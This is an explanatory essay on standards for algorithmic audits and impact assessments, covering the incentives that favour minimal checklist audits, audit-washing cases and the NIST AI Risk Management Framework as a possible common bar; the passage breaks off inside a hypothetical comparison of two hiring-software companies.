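# Standards for algorithmic audits and impact assessments, and the role of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

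## What audits and impact assessments are, and what a standard for them would fix

An algorithmic audit examines an AI system, or the organisation running it, against stated criteria and ends in a finding. An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured forecast of whom a system may harm or benefit and what its owner will do about it. The organisation that builds or uses the system usually writes the assessment. Governments have turned to both as AI has spread through hiring, policing, welfare and online platforms. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to undergo independent audits, New York City requires employers to commission audits of hiring software, and Canada's government has adopted impact assessments for automated decisions.

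Such rules seldom explain what separates a good audit from a poor one. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) observed in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that most proposed policies give little guidance on auditors' qualifications or quality control. Auditors also have no agreed way of working. A normative standard would fill that gap by stating what an audit or assessment must do to count as adequate. In the United States, the main candidate is the AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published in January 2023.

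### The difference between an audit and an impact assessment

Suppose a city wants software that ranks benefit claims by how likely they are to need a fraud investigation. Before switching it on, officials carry out an impact assessment. They work out who might be ranked highly despite having done nothing wrong, whether a claimant's address might act as a proxy for ethnicity, how a needless investigation would harm a family, and how caseworkers will catch mistakes. The result is a list of risks and a plan for each. A year later, an auditor checks the city's evidence against a list of requirements, such as testing the ranking for bias twice a year and recording who can alter the data, and reports which ones the city meets. The main distinction for Lam and colleagues is that an audit needs a determined outcome, such as a pass or a fail, so that its readers can act on it, whereas an assessment's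 output is open-ended.

Dutch authorities have used both instruments on software of this kind. Amsterdam's Smart Check labelled each welfare application as worth investigating or not, rather than ranking them, using 15 data points that included income, assets and housing. According to the city's own description in the Algorithm Register entry *Researchworthiness*, officials carried out a data protection impact assessment and a human rights assessment, among others, and recorded the risks that remained. They also planned for one employee to check each label, a second to investigate and a third to decide. The entry reports that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The assessments could only forecast how the system would perform in use, which the city tested in a live pilot from April to July 2023. Some biases remained, including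 one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

One example of an audit comes from the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines how the government spends and manages public money. The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the court first had to write one, which it did in 2021. It then checked nine algorithms against those requirements. *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that three met them all. The algorithm that helps award housing benefit was among the six that did not, and the auditors faulted the general IT controls of the department running it. The police had not checked their crime-forecasting system for bias.

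Timing only roughly distinguishes audits from impact assessments. Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) includes a type of impact assessment that researchers carry out after a system is in use, and *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) allows for audits before, during and after deployment. The terms also overlap in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which uses "assessment" for any effort to determine the properties of an AI system or company, so every audit is an assessment. The ambiguity is a bigger problem for people who have to comply with a law that mentions an "audit", since the word may mean a self-assessment or a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data, as the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out.

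### Who audits, and what they examine

Auditors differ in their relation to the auditee, the organisation whose system they examine. In a first-party audit, the organisation examines its own system. Its staff know the system and have full access to it, but they seldom publish what they find. Amazon's internal review of a hiring algorithm became known in 2018, when the company dropped the tool because it discriminated against women. In a second-party audit, the auditor is a contractor or customer with a stake in the organisation. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) gives the example of HireVue, a candidate-screening company that hired the consultancy ORCAA. HireVue then drew criticism for misrepresenting the results and putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an outsider with no such stake. In a well-known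 case, the news organisation ProPublica audited software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and showed that it falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones.

Researchers disagree about whether an auditor paid by the auditee is a second or third party. Birhane and colleagues count any auditor with a contract as internal, including the "independent auditors" whom platforms must engage under the Digital Services Act. Lam and colleagues accept a paid auditor as a third party if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, because financial auditing works that way. A law that requires an "independent" audit without defining the term therefore leaves unclear whether an auditor paid by the auditee qualifies.

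Audits also differ in what they examine. In some, the auditor feeds chosen cases into a model and compares the outputs. In the Gender Shades study of 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs through three commercial systems that classify faces by gender. Error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women, against 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men, according to *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance* (Nandi, 2025). When researchers repeated the test a year later, all three companies had released versions with smaller gaps. Other audits examine an organisation's procedures, such as how it assembles training data, tests a system before release and monitors it afterwards. The Dutch auditors took this approach and found that six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Still others study effects on people. *A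 Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2024) defines an impact audit, which is different from an impact assessment, as one that investigates the types, severity and prevalence of a system's effects on individuals, groups and the environment. In one study of child welfare algorithms, researchers held workshops with front-line workers and the families concerned.

Testing outputs has the large advantage that outsiders can often do it without permission, but a skewed output does not show what caused it. Examining procedures can reveal the cause, such as unrepresentative training data or poor testing, but the auditor needs the company's cooperation. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) concludes that auditors should combine the two and also follow the effects over time. The benefits example shows why, since a ranking could pass every statistical test and still do harm if caseworkers treat everyone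 near the top of the list as a fraudster.

### Where the instruments came from

Impact assessment began outside computing. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action will affect the "quality of the human environment" before they take it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applied a similar idea to personal data. An organisation must assess risky processing in advance and, if the risk is high, consult the data protection authority.

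Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, adapted these models for the AI Now Institute, a research institute that studies the social effects of AI. They wrote for public agencies only, and their proposal had five elements:

- The agency assesses its existing and proposed systems for effects on fairness, justice and bias.
- It gives outside researchers a way to review the systems over time.
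- It tells the public, before acquiring a system, what the system is for and what the assessment found.
- It invites public comment.
- The government gives affected people a way to challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use.

Most of this went beyond data-protection practice. Reisman and colleagues noted that under that practice, organisations do not share their assessments with the public and no outside researchers review them. They also wanted agencies to repeat the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years. They thought the right of challenge was essential, because without oversight an assessment could become "a checkbox that agencies mark off and forget". Canada's government took up the general recommendation.

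Algorithmic auditing draws on two traditions with different aims, financial audit and the audit study of social science. Modern financial audit dates from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Shareholders needed a check on the managers who ran large firms with their money, and professional bodies soon formed to certify independent auditors. From the 1980s auditors also began to examine a company's processes for future risks as well as its past transactions. The audit study is a field experiment that researchers have used since the 1950s to detect discrimination. In a well-known study from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers similar fictitious résumés under different names, and those with white-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks. Gender Shades applied the same logic to software. By 2022 this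 literature was sizeable, and Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies of AI from the previous five years.

Mökander describes a tension between professional auditing and audit studies. Professional auditors provide "comfort", a term he takes from the accounting scholar Michael Power, while audit studies have often been adversarial, aiming to expose an injustice and provoke a response. A company buying an audit and a campaigner demanding one may therefore want different things. A standard for audits has to serve one of these purposes or specify how it will serve both.

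### What a standard could fix

A standard could fix five things about audits: scope, method, pass mark, the auditor's competence and independence, and disclosure. These draw on two lists of what an audit regime must settle. Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, list the auditor's scope, independence and access, along with standards and transparency. Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, wants laws to define which systems must be audited, how auditors should test them, who may do so and which metrics capture the risk.

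Scope determines which systems an audit or assessment examines, and how much of each. Reisman and colleagues point out that an overly broad definition of the systems covered would make an agency assess the spell-checker an official uses on meeting notes, while an overly narrow one would miss software that assigns children to schools. Even when the right system is covered, the scope can leave out part of it. In the benefits example, a scope limited to the ranking model would omit the caseworkers who act on it. Brundage and colleagues, writing about the companies that build the most capable AI models, want auditors to look at the whole company, because evaluating one component in isolation can support a false conclusion about the overall risk.

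Method covers what the auditor does and what evidence is enough. An auditor can test the system directly or check the quality of the auditee's own tests. Lam and colleagues say that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping, while checking the auditee's tests is more efficient and keeps auditors from having to judge their own work. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, ranging from one where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides to one, not yet feasible, where the auditor could rule out material deception.

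A pass mark sets the result that counts as good enough. One example from US employment practice is the four-fifths rule, under which the selection rate of a disadvantaged group should be at least 80 percent of the rate for the most favoured group. If software sends 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women through to interview, the ratio is 30/40, or 0.75, and the employer can expect closer attention from regulators. A rule can also prescribe a measurement without a pass mark, as New York City did when it made employers publish such ratios without requiring them to act on a bad one. Many rules for AI prescribe neither. They are process standards, which set out the steps an organisation must take but not the results its system must reach. Under a process standard, the city in the benefits example might have to "monitor for bias" but could decide for itself how much bias was too much.

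A standard could set who may conduct an audit, so that auditors are competent and independent. It might demand training, bar auditors from selling other services to the organisations they audit, or require accreditation, which is formal recognition by an authorised body that an auditor has those qualities. In 2024 Groves found that the technology sector had no formal standards of practice, certification schemes or professional bodies for algorithm audits.

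A standard's disclosure rules would determine who learns the result of an audit. Most AI audits go unpublished, often because the client's contract forbids publication. A standard could require less than full publication. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish a redacted report and give the full one to their boards and, in some cases, to regulators.

These choices are largely independent, so a rule can set strict requirements for one and none for the others. Even the strictest test is of little use to the public if the company picks a friendly auditor and doesn't publish the report.

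### Frameworks, standards, certificates and laws

Four kinds of document can standardise audits and impact assessments, and they differ in precision and force. A voluntary framework is organised guidance that anyone may follow in whole or in part, such as the AI RMF, which NIST wrote as directed by a 2020 US statute. A technical standard is a specification that a recognised body adopts through a formal procedure, usually in terms definite enough to check. Auditing has its own standards, such as ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts, which requires audit criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. In a certification scheme, an outside body checks an applicant against such a specification and issues a certificate, as the US Green Building Council's LEED programme does for buildings. A law creates a duty and sets a penalty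 for breaching it.

Legislators rarely write the technical detail themselves, but they can rely on other bodies to supply it. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 set up a non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which writes the standards for auditing US public companies and inspects the firms that audit them. The EU's AI Act relies on conformity assessments, which check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, and for some systems an accredited outside body must take part. A legislature can also name a voluntary framework in a statute, either requiring companies to follow it or protecting them in court if they did. The framework then gains legal force although its text is unchanged, and guidance that its drafters deliberately left flexible has to be used to judge whether a company complied.

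British regulators ask what standards algorithmic systems should be assessed against in *Algorithmic audit*, a paper from the DRCF, their joint forum on digital regulation. Proposed answers differ on which elements a standard must fix (scope, method, pass mark, auditor, disclosure) and which it can leave to judgement. They also differ on who should set the standard: a legislature, an agency such as NIST, the auditing profession, the companies themselves, or the people whose claims the software ranks.

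## Why undefined quality leads to minimal checklists

If a law requires an audit but does not define a good one, a company can comply by buying a poor one. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so it can pick one who asks for little. Regulators, customers and the people whom the system ranks or rejects often see only a summary, and can't tell from it whether the auditor spent weeks testing the system or an afternoon filling in a template. Thorough work costs more and may reveal faults that the company then has to fix or defend in court. Companies therefore have an incentive to buy the cheapest document that meets the wording of the law, which is usually a short checklist.

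This can happen even when everyone is honest. A manager with two quotes for a legally sufficient audit will struggle to justify the more expensive one to her boss, and an auditor who insists on extra tests may lose the client to one who doesn't. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop AI companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

### What a minimal audit saves

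The figures here are purely illustrative. Suppose a thorough audit costs $150,000 and a minimal one $15,000. A company that buys the minimal audit saves $135,000 but risks a penalty if a regulator finds it inadequate. On money alone, the minimal audit pays unless

chance of being caught × penalty > $135,000.

With a penalty of $500,000, the chance of being caught must exceed 27 percent (135,000/500,000) to make a minimal audit the more expensive choice. With a penalty of $100,000, a minimal audit saves money even if the regulator catches every offender.

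A company has more reason to choose the minimal audit if it fears what a thorough one might find. Suppose the thorough audit has a 30 percent chance of revealing a fault that would cost $400,000 to fix and that nobody would otherwise notice. That adds an expected cost of $120,000, so the minimal audit now saves $255,000 on average, and the chance of being caught must exceed 51 percent for the thorough audit to be the cheaper choice. A company that expects the fault to surface anyway has less reason to avoid looking.

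To catch a company, a regulator has to examine its audit and then prove that the audit fell short. The chance of being caught is the chance of an examination multiplied by the chance of proof. Without a standard, proof is difficult, because the company can answer that the law required an audit and it had one. The table uses the same $500,000 penalty and leaves out the cost of any faults.

| Situation | Chance of examination | Chance of proof | Chance of being caught | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice |
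|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard, frequent checks | 50% | 10% | 5% | $25,000 | Minimal audit |
| Standard, frequent checks | 50% | 80% | 40% | $200,000 | Thorough audit |
| Standard, rare checks | 2% | 80% | 1.6% | $8,000 | Minimal audit |

The standard gives the regulator something to measure the audit against, which raises the expected penalty from $25,000 to $200,000 and makes the thorough audit the cheaper choice. It has almost no effect if the regulator examines few audits. Even a regulator who could prove every shortfall would have to examine more than 27 percent of audits to make the thorough audit cheaper. The standard also has to require thorough work, because a minimal audit would meet a weaker standard.

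### Why good audits lose out and poor ones become normal

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses second-hand cars to show how a market can fail when buyers cannot see quality. In the model, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much, so every car should be sold. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all of them sell at one price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw, and the average car is worth only about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price p up to 2, average quality is p/2 and a buyer values the average car at 3p/4, which is less than p, so nobody buys.

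A careful auditor has a similar problem, since she can't charge extra for care that nobody can see. Akerlof also noted that in such markets the rewards for good quality go mostly to sellers as a group. Each careful audit makes audits in general look more trustworthy, which helps careless auditors sell theirs.

Akerlof's car buyers would gladly pay for a good car if they could recognise one, but a company may know that its audit is thin and prefer it that way. The people who would want a thorough audit, such as claimants ranked by a city's fraud software, take no part in the sale. Companies also have a legal duty to buy an audit, whatever its quality, so the market for poor audits continues instead of disappearing.

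Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, helps explain why thin audits can satisfy honest people. His book *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) examines what LSE's summary of his research calls an explosion in auditing as a form of governance. Power linked this growth to the checking of control systems, according to Cnam's *Séminaire "Philosophie et Management"*, notes from a French seminar on his work. An auditor of the city's fraud software could confirm that there is a policy on monitoring bias, an officer responsible for it and a set of signed minutes without ever testing whether the ranking is biased. Such an audit can be a ritual in the sense that everyone has done their job and feels reassured. A larger penalty would not help if the standard itself consisted of checks on paperwork.

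Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, described how paperwork can come to define what the law requires. US civil rights statutes banned discrimination at work but didn't make clear how employers should comply. Employers responded by writing anti-discrimination policies, setting up grievance procedures and appointing equal-opportunity officers. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argued that judges gradually accepted these measures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they reduced discrimination. If AI audits follow the same path, the checklists that companies adopt while the law is vague will become the standard that regulators and courts later apply. It would then become harder over time to prove that an audit fell short, because even a thin audit would meet everyone's expectations. This is a reason not to wait too long for good practice to emerge on its own.

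### Evidence from companies and auditors

In a paper for the German Marshall Fund, Goodman and Trehu (2022) warn of audit-washing, the use of a weak audit to claim that a system is safe or lawful. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, often settles privacy cases by making the company hire an outside assessor, who checks the company against its own goals rather than an external standard. In one of the paper's examples, Google submitted an assessment of this kind that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google several times during the period it covered, including in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

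Their longest example is less clear-cut. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit. Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, led it with the lawyer Megan Cacace. Their 89-page final report, published in July 2020, called the company's approach to civil rights "too reactive and piecemeal" and described its decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump as a significant setback. Auditors chosen by the company thus reached harsh conclusions without any external standard. But Facebook gave no concrete guarantees, and its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said that it would not make every change the auditors called for. An audit can be critical without standards, but the auditor then decides how rigorous to be, and the company decides how to respond.

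Goodman and Trehu argue that any rule requiring audits must settle who conducts them, what they cover, why and how. They apply these questions to the Stop Discrimination by Algorithms Act of 2021, a Washington, DC, bill under which businesses would audit themselves every year. The audit would cover a system's input data and its decisions, though apparently not the staff who act on them. Its purpose was clear, because civil rights law already banned the discrimination the audit would look for. But the bill left the method entirely to the business, which only had to describe it to the attorney general. Method accounts for much of the difference between a $15,000 audit and a $150,000 one, so businesses could still choose the cheaper one. The EU's Digital Services Act originally had a similar gap. The accounting firm Deloitte noted that platforms and the auditors they chose would have to work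 out the detailed method themselves.

The British regulators' report *Auditing algorithms* (DRCF, 2022) found similar concerns in two workshops and 14 interviews with academics, start-ups, civil society groups and officials. Participants feared a "wild west" in which anyone could start selling audits without any assurance of quality. Specific rules were lacking outside highly regulated sectors such as health and aviation, and some participants found the existing standards too vague to test anything against. The regulators concluded that an audit without agreed standards can offer advice but not assurance. They also raised the possibility, which the incentive argument leaves out, that companies unsure what a good audit looks like may not commission one at all. That is more likely where audits are voluntary.

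*Who Audits the Auditors?* provides the fullest data on AI auditors. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in AI auditing or closely related work. They received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit, and interviewed 10 leaders in the field. Only 7 percent of auditors said they used a standardised framework and set of tools. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied some documentation and four supplied results.

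The auditors were more likely to check what they could measure. About 77 percent assessed accuracy and statistical fairness, and the same share assessed the quality of training data, but only 51 percent examined whether people had a way to report harm. Although 41 percent called it critical to involve the people most at risk, only two respondents provided documentation that they had done so.

The answers also fit the incentive argument. Auditors ranked companies' reluctance to be audited and the cost of conducting audits as their biggest obstacles. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran the audit firm Parity, said many legal teams feel safer not knowing how much their models discriminate. Cathy O'Neil, the head of the consultancy ORCAA, said she couldn't demand publication because clients would not hire her. About 65 percent of auditors had no commitment from the auditee to fix problems within a set time,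 and 80 percent had recommended changes that the auditee never made.

Only 1 percent of respondents thought existing regulation was sufficient, while 95 percent favoured mandatory audits and 82 percent favoured mandatory disclosure of at least the key results. They disagreed about how to define quality, with 47 percent wanting the law to spell out what an audit involves and 53 percent preferring standards and guidelines without an explicit definition. O'Sullivan expected disingenuous firms to rush in if a law required "audits" without defining them, whereas O'Neil feared that a legal definition would be too narrow. Accrediting auditors was among the least popular of 13 proposals.

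These figures support the premises of the incentive argument better than its conclusion. They show that auditors lack a shared method and depend on clients who worry about cost and liability, but the researchers did not grade the audits. Most respondents were American, and some sell audits and would profit from a mandate.

Later studies are narrower but describe similar conditions. *Audit Cards* (2025) draws on interviews with 10 experts on AI evaluation, several of whom said that people judge an evaluator's quality informally, from reputation and impressions of past work. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of writing on audits of whole AI systems, counted more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over half of the documents specified no explicit role for an auditor, which the review attributes to the absence of enforceable standards. In US aviation, by contrast,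 outside auditors must complete specific training. About two-thirds of the AI audits were only concepts or proposals, so the review is better evidence of how researchers imagine audits than of what auditors do.

### When quality survives without a standard

The calculation above leaves out whatever a company gains from a thorough audit. If the gain exceeds $135,000, the company will buy one without any threat of a penalty. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) describes audits as a way to reduce what outsiders don't know about a company and so increase investors' confidence. Suppose a company would make $1 million from a contract, and a thorough audit raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. The audit then brings in $200,000 on average and more than pays for itself. But if the customer can't tell a thorough audit from a minimal one, the minimal one would raise the company's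 chances just as much.

Some customers can judge the quality of an audit. Akerlof pointed out that merchants who can identify good cars and guarantee their quality can profit from doing so. Expert customers play a similar role in security auditing, a field close to AI auditing. Cloud providers and payroll processors commission SOC 2 reports, in which licensed accountants examine how well a company protects its customers' data. In February 2026, accountants quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* said that a savvy business partner will spot a cookie-cutter report and may reject it. Such a partner knows the subject, receives a detailed report and can take its business elsewhere, advantages that a job applicant or benefit claimant seldom has.

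Quality can decline even when customers are experts. SOC 2 has professional standards, and only licensed accounting firms can issue the reports. Yet dozens of software vendors now sell tools for preparing them and refer clients to networks of accounting firms. Some promise results within weeks or even hours. The vendors argue that they make the service more accessible and efficient. Their critics in the profession complain of intense pressure on fees, and one said that any five reports from some firms are identical apart from the client's logo. Many companies want the report mainly to satisfy a contract, and if the other party just files it, nobody uses the expertise that could have exposed poor work.

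In response, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has changed how accountants review each other's work. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, from May 2026, engagements with identical reports, risk assessments and tests breach professional standards. A reviewer can prove this breach only by comparing reports, and one who opens a single file will often miss it because a copied report can look fine on its own. Reviewers who see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, may now select several engagements, often about five, and compare them.

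Reputation can sustain quality if outsiders can see an auditor's work. In the field scan, every individual whom more than one respondent named among the best auditors had published at least one audit. Confidentiality agreements prevent many auditors from building a reputation this way.

Reputational damage can also come too late. In early 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for security reports and sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped them. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that, if this is true, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect real testing. Delve denies the accusations, describes its materials as standard templates and says independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. The start-up accelerator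 Y Combinator quietly dropped the company, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). By then Delve had been valued at $300 million.

Liability works best where the law already defines the harm. Investors can sue a financial auditor who fails to identify misstatements in a company's accounts, and courts can judge the auditor's work against detailed accounting rules. Goodman and Trehu think self-audits might even be enough under the Washington bill, because civil rights law is clear about what counts as discrimination. Where people understand the harms less well, a court has little to judge an auditor against, and auditors who fear lawsuits may become too cautious to be useful. Liability for the harm itself can also backfire by giving companies like those O'Sullivan described a reason not to look for it.

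Unlike auditees, insurers may have a financial reason to want a thorough examination if they pay out when a certified system fails. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported that the accountants' institute had joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer a certification for AI systems and agents. However, the partners describe the certification as a review of business risk, and some harms cost the business nothing. If software wrongly flags a family for a fraud investigation and the family never sues, the insurer has no more reason than the company to look for the fault.

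## The case for the NIST framework as the common bar

A legislature that wants to stop companies from buying minimal audits can write its own standard or name an existing one. In the United States, the obvious choice is the AI RMF. NIST designed it to help organisations manage the risks of AI, not to set a pass mark for audits, so anyone who proposes it as a common bar has to show that it can serve both purposes.

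### Why a legislature might choose it

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST, a public agency, to write the framework. Before publishing *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST issued a formal request for information, held three well-attended workshops, and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The framework gives regulators and courts a benchmark other than common industry practice.

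Open consultation does not give everyone equal influence, since a software company can send staff to every workshop and a benefit claimant usually can't attend them all. NIST also wrote the framework mainly for the people who design, build, deploy and use AI. It treats the communities a system may affect as a separate audience, whose role is to inform the primary audience.

The framework covers much more than a bias test does, from whether AI is the right tool to how to retire a system safely. In the benefits example, officials who followed the whole framework would compare the ranking software with alternatives that don't use AI, define how caseworkers oversee the ranking, and give claimants a way to report problems and appeal.

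Anyone can download the framework for free, including the people whom a system ranks or rejects. NIST has published "crosswalks", which align the framework with other AI frameworks and international standards. The text is available in several languages, including Japanese and Arabic. A company that operates in several countries may therefore be able to reuse some of its work across them.

The framework appeals to legislators in large part because it keeps statutes short. A statute can name the framework in one sentence, as some US states have done, and leave the technical detail to NIST, which employs engineers. NIST can then revise the framework as the technology changes, without a new vote.

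Another argument is that many companies already use the framework, so a legal duty to follow it would cause little disruption, but there is little evidence for this. NIST's main web page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, links to examples of organisations building on the framework. These show that organisations can use it, but not how many do or how thoroughly. There was also no proof that the framework works when it was published in 2023, and NIST left evaluating whether it makes AI systems more trustworthy to future work.

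### What the framework contains

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be for individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment. Under this definition, a needless fraud investigation is a harm even if the family never sues and the city loses nothing.

The first half of the framework describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI:

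- Valid and reliable: the system does what it is meant to do, and goes on doing it in the conditions where people use it.
- Safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- Secure and resilient: it can withstand attacks and unexpected events, or recover from them.
- Accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the results.
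- Explainable and interpretable: people can learn how the system reached an output and what that output means.
- Privacy-enhanced: it respects people's anonymity and their control over information about themselves.
- Fair, with harmful bias managed.

The last of these covers more than unequal statistics. NIST distinguishes three kinds of bias, and all of them could affect the benefits software. Systemic bias could enter if investigators have spent years concentrating on one neighbourhood, computational and statistical bias if the training data contain too few claimants from a small ethnic group, and human-cognitive bias if a caseworker reads a high rank as proof of guilt. A city that tested only for statistical bias could miss the other two. NIST adds that a system can treat demographic groups about equally and still be unfair, for example if people with disabilities can't use it.

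The characteristics sometimes conflict. Techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are scarce, and the loss of accuracy can affect fairness. NIST wants organisations to resolve such conflicts openly and justify the result, but it gives no formula for doing so and leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement.

The second half of the framework contains its Core, which groups the work of managing AI risk under four functions. Govern applies to the whole organisation, while Map, Measure and Manage can apply to a single system. Each function has categories, and each category has subcategories, which are numbered outcomes that an auditor could check.

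| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility and trains staff | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Works out a system's purpose, setting and likely effects | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides whether to proceed, treats the risks and responds to failures | 4 | 13 |
| Total | | 19 | 72 |

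In the benefits example, under Govern, the city would, among other things, list the software in an inventory and make senior officials responsible for decisions about its risks. Under Map, officials would record what the ranking is for, whom a mistake could hurt, how badly and how often. Under Measure, they would test the software's accuracy, security, privacy and bias before launch and while it is in use. Under Manage, they would decide whether to launch it, plan for the most serious risks and make sure someone can switch it off. NIST expects organisations to return to each function as the system and its surroundings change.

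The framework's online companion, the Playbook, gives background, suggested actions and questions for each subcategory. Some of its suggestions would make an auditor's job much easier. NIST's *Measure*, the part of the Playbook on testing, recommends that organisations record the metrics they considered but did not use, and justify any decision not to measure a risk. Without such a record, a company could try five measures of bias and report only the one that looked best. But the Playbook is voluntary too, so organisations can pick the suggestions that suit them.

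About half of the 72 subcategories, including 15 of the 18 under Map, call for an organisation to document something. This suits auditors, who need records, but it also leaves room for the ritual checks on paperwork that Michael Power's work helps to explain. A few subcategories demand more. MEASURE 2.5 requires the organisation to demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable. MEASURE 2.6 requires it to demonstrate that the system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to accept.

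### Turning subcategories into audit questions

A subcategory describes a state of affairs. The full text of MAP 1.5, for example, is "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." An auditor who only asks whether this is true will get a yes. It is more useful to ask for evidence that a company could not easily produce without having done the work. The table shows how four subcategories might become such questions.

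| Subcategory | What it calls for | Possible audit question |
|---|---|---|
| MAP 1.5 | Documented risk tolerances | What error rate, or gap between groups, would have stopped the company, and did it set that limit before it saw the results? |
| MEASURE 1.3 | Regular assessments that involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, or both | Who assessed the system, to whom do they report, and could they delay its release? |
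| MEASURE 2.11 | An evaluation of fairness and bias, with documented results | Which groups did the company compare, on what data and by what measure, and what did it find? |
| MANAGE 1.1 | A decision on whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed | Who decided, on what evidence, and what result would have led them to say no? |

The questions work best together. Suppose the city decides in advance not to launch the software if honest claimants in one group are more than 1.25 times as likely to be near the top of the list as honest claimants in another. That limit is the city's answer to the question on MAP 1.5. The test for MEASURE 2.11 then shows that the software ranks 9 percent of honest claimants born abroad near the top, against 6 percent of those born in the country, a ratio of 1.5. If officials launch the software anyway, they have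 to explain in their record for MANAGE 1.1 why they ignored their own limit. An auditor who asked only about MEASURE 2.11 would note only that the city had evaluated bias.

The timing of the limit matters because officials who set it after seeing the result could choose 1.6 and pass. NIST expects most organisations to begin with Map once their governance is in place, but allows them to carry out the functions in any order. A regulator that wanted the limit set before the result was known would have to require it.

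The framework and its Playbook support most of the detailed questions a demanding auditor would ask. MEASURE 2.1 calls for documentation of the test data, metrics and tools. MEASURE 2.3 calls for evidence of performance in conditions similar to those of actual use. NIST suggests breaking results down by characteristics such as race, age, gender and region. It also suggests checking that the people who test a system have enough independence and resources to do it properly. Finally, it suggests that the organisation document how it arrived at its risk tolerance and review that tolerance in light of monitoring.

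Outsiders have begun similar work. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US civil-society group, set out to distil the framework into clearer instructions. Its *Framing the Risk Management Framework* interprets the Measure function as calling for regular tests of validity, reliability, transparency, accountability, safety, security and fairness. An auditor could use this list to decide what to test, but it doesn't specify how good the results must be.

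The text does less to ensure independence. Because MEASURE 1.3 joins internal experts and independent assessors with "and/or", a company can meet it by asking a colleague from another team. The result is a first-party audit, even if that colleague is competent and candid. The same subcategory calls for consulting affected communities only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company with a high tolerance for risk could decide that it need not consult anyone.

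### Two companies that could both claim MEASURE 2.11

Consider two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, that sell software for choosing which job applicants to interview. Both programs make the same choices when the companies run them on the records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Alder files a two-line memo:

"We compared selection rates for men and women. The ratio was 0.93, so we see no cause for concern."

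The arithmetic is correct. The software selected 400 of the men and 370 of the women, a ratio of about 0.93, which is well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

Birch also breaks the results down by age and finds a problem.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio to men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, all ages | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women under 50 | 800 | 320 | 40% | 1.00 |
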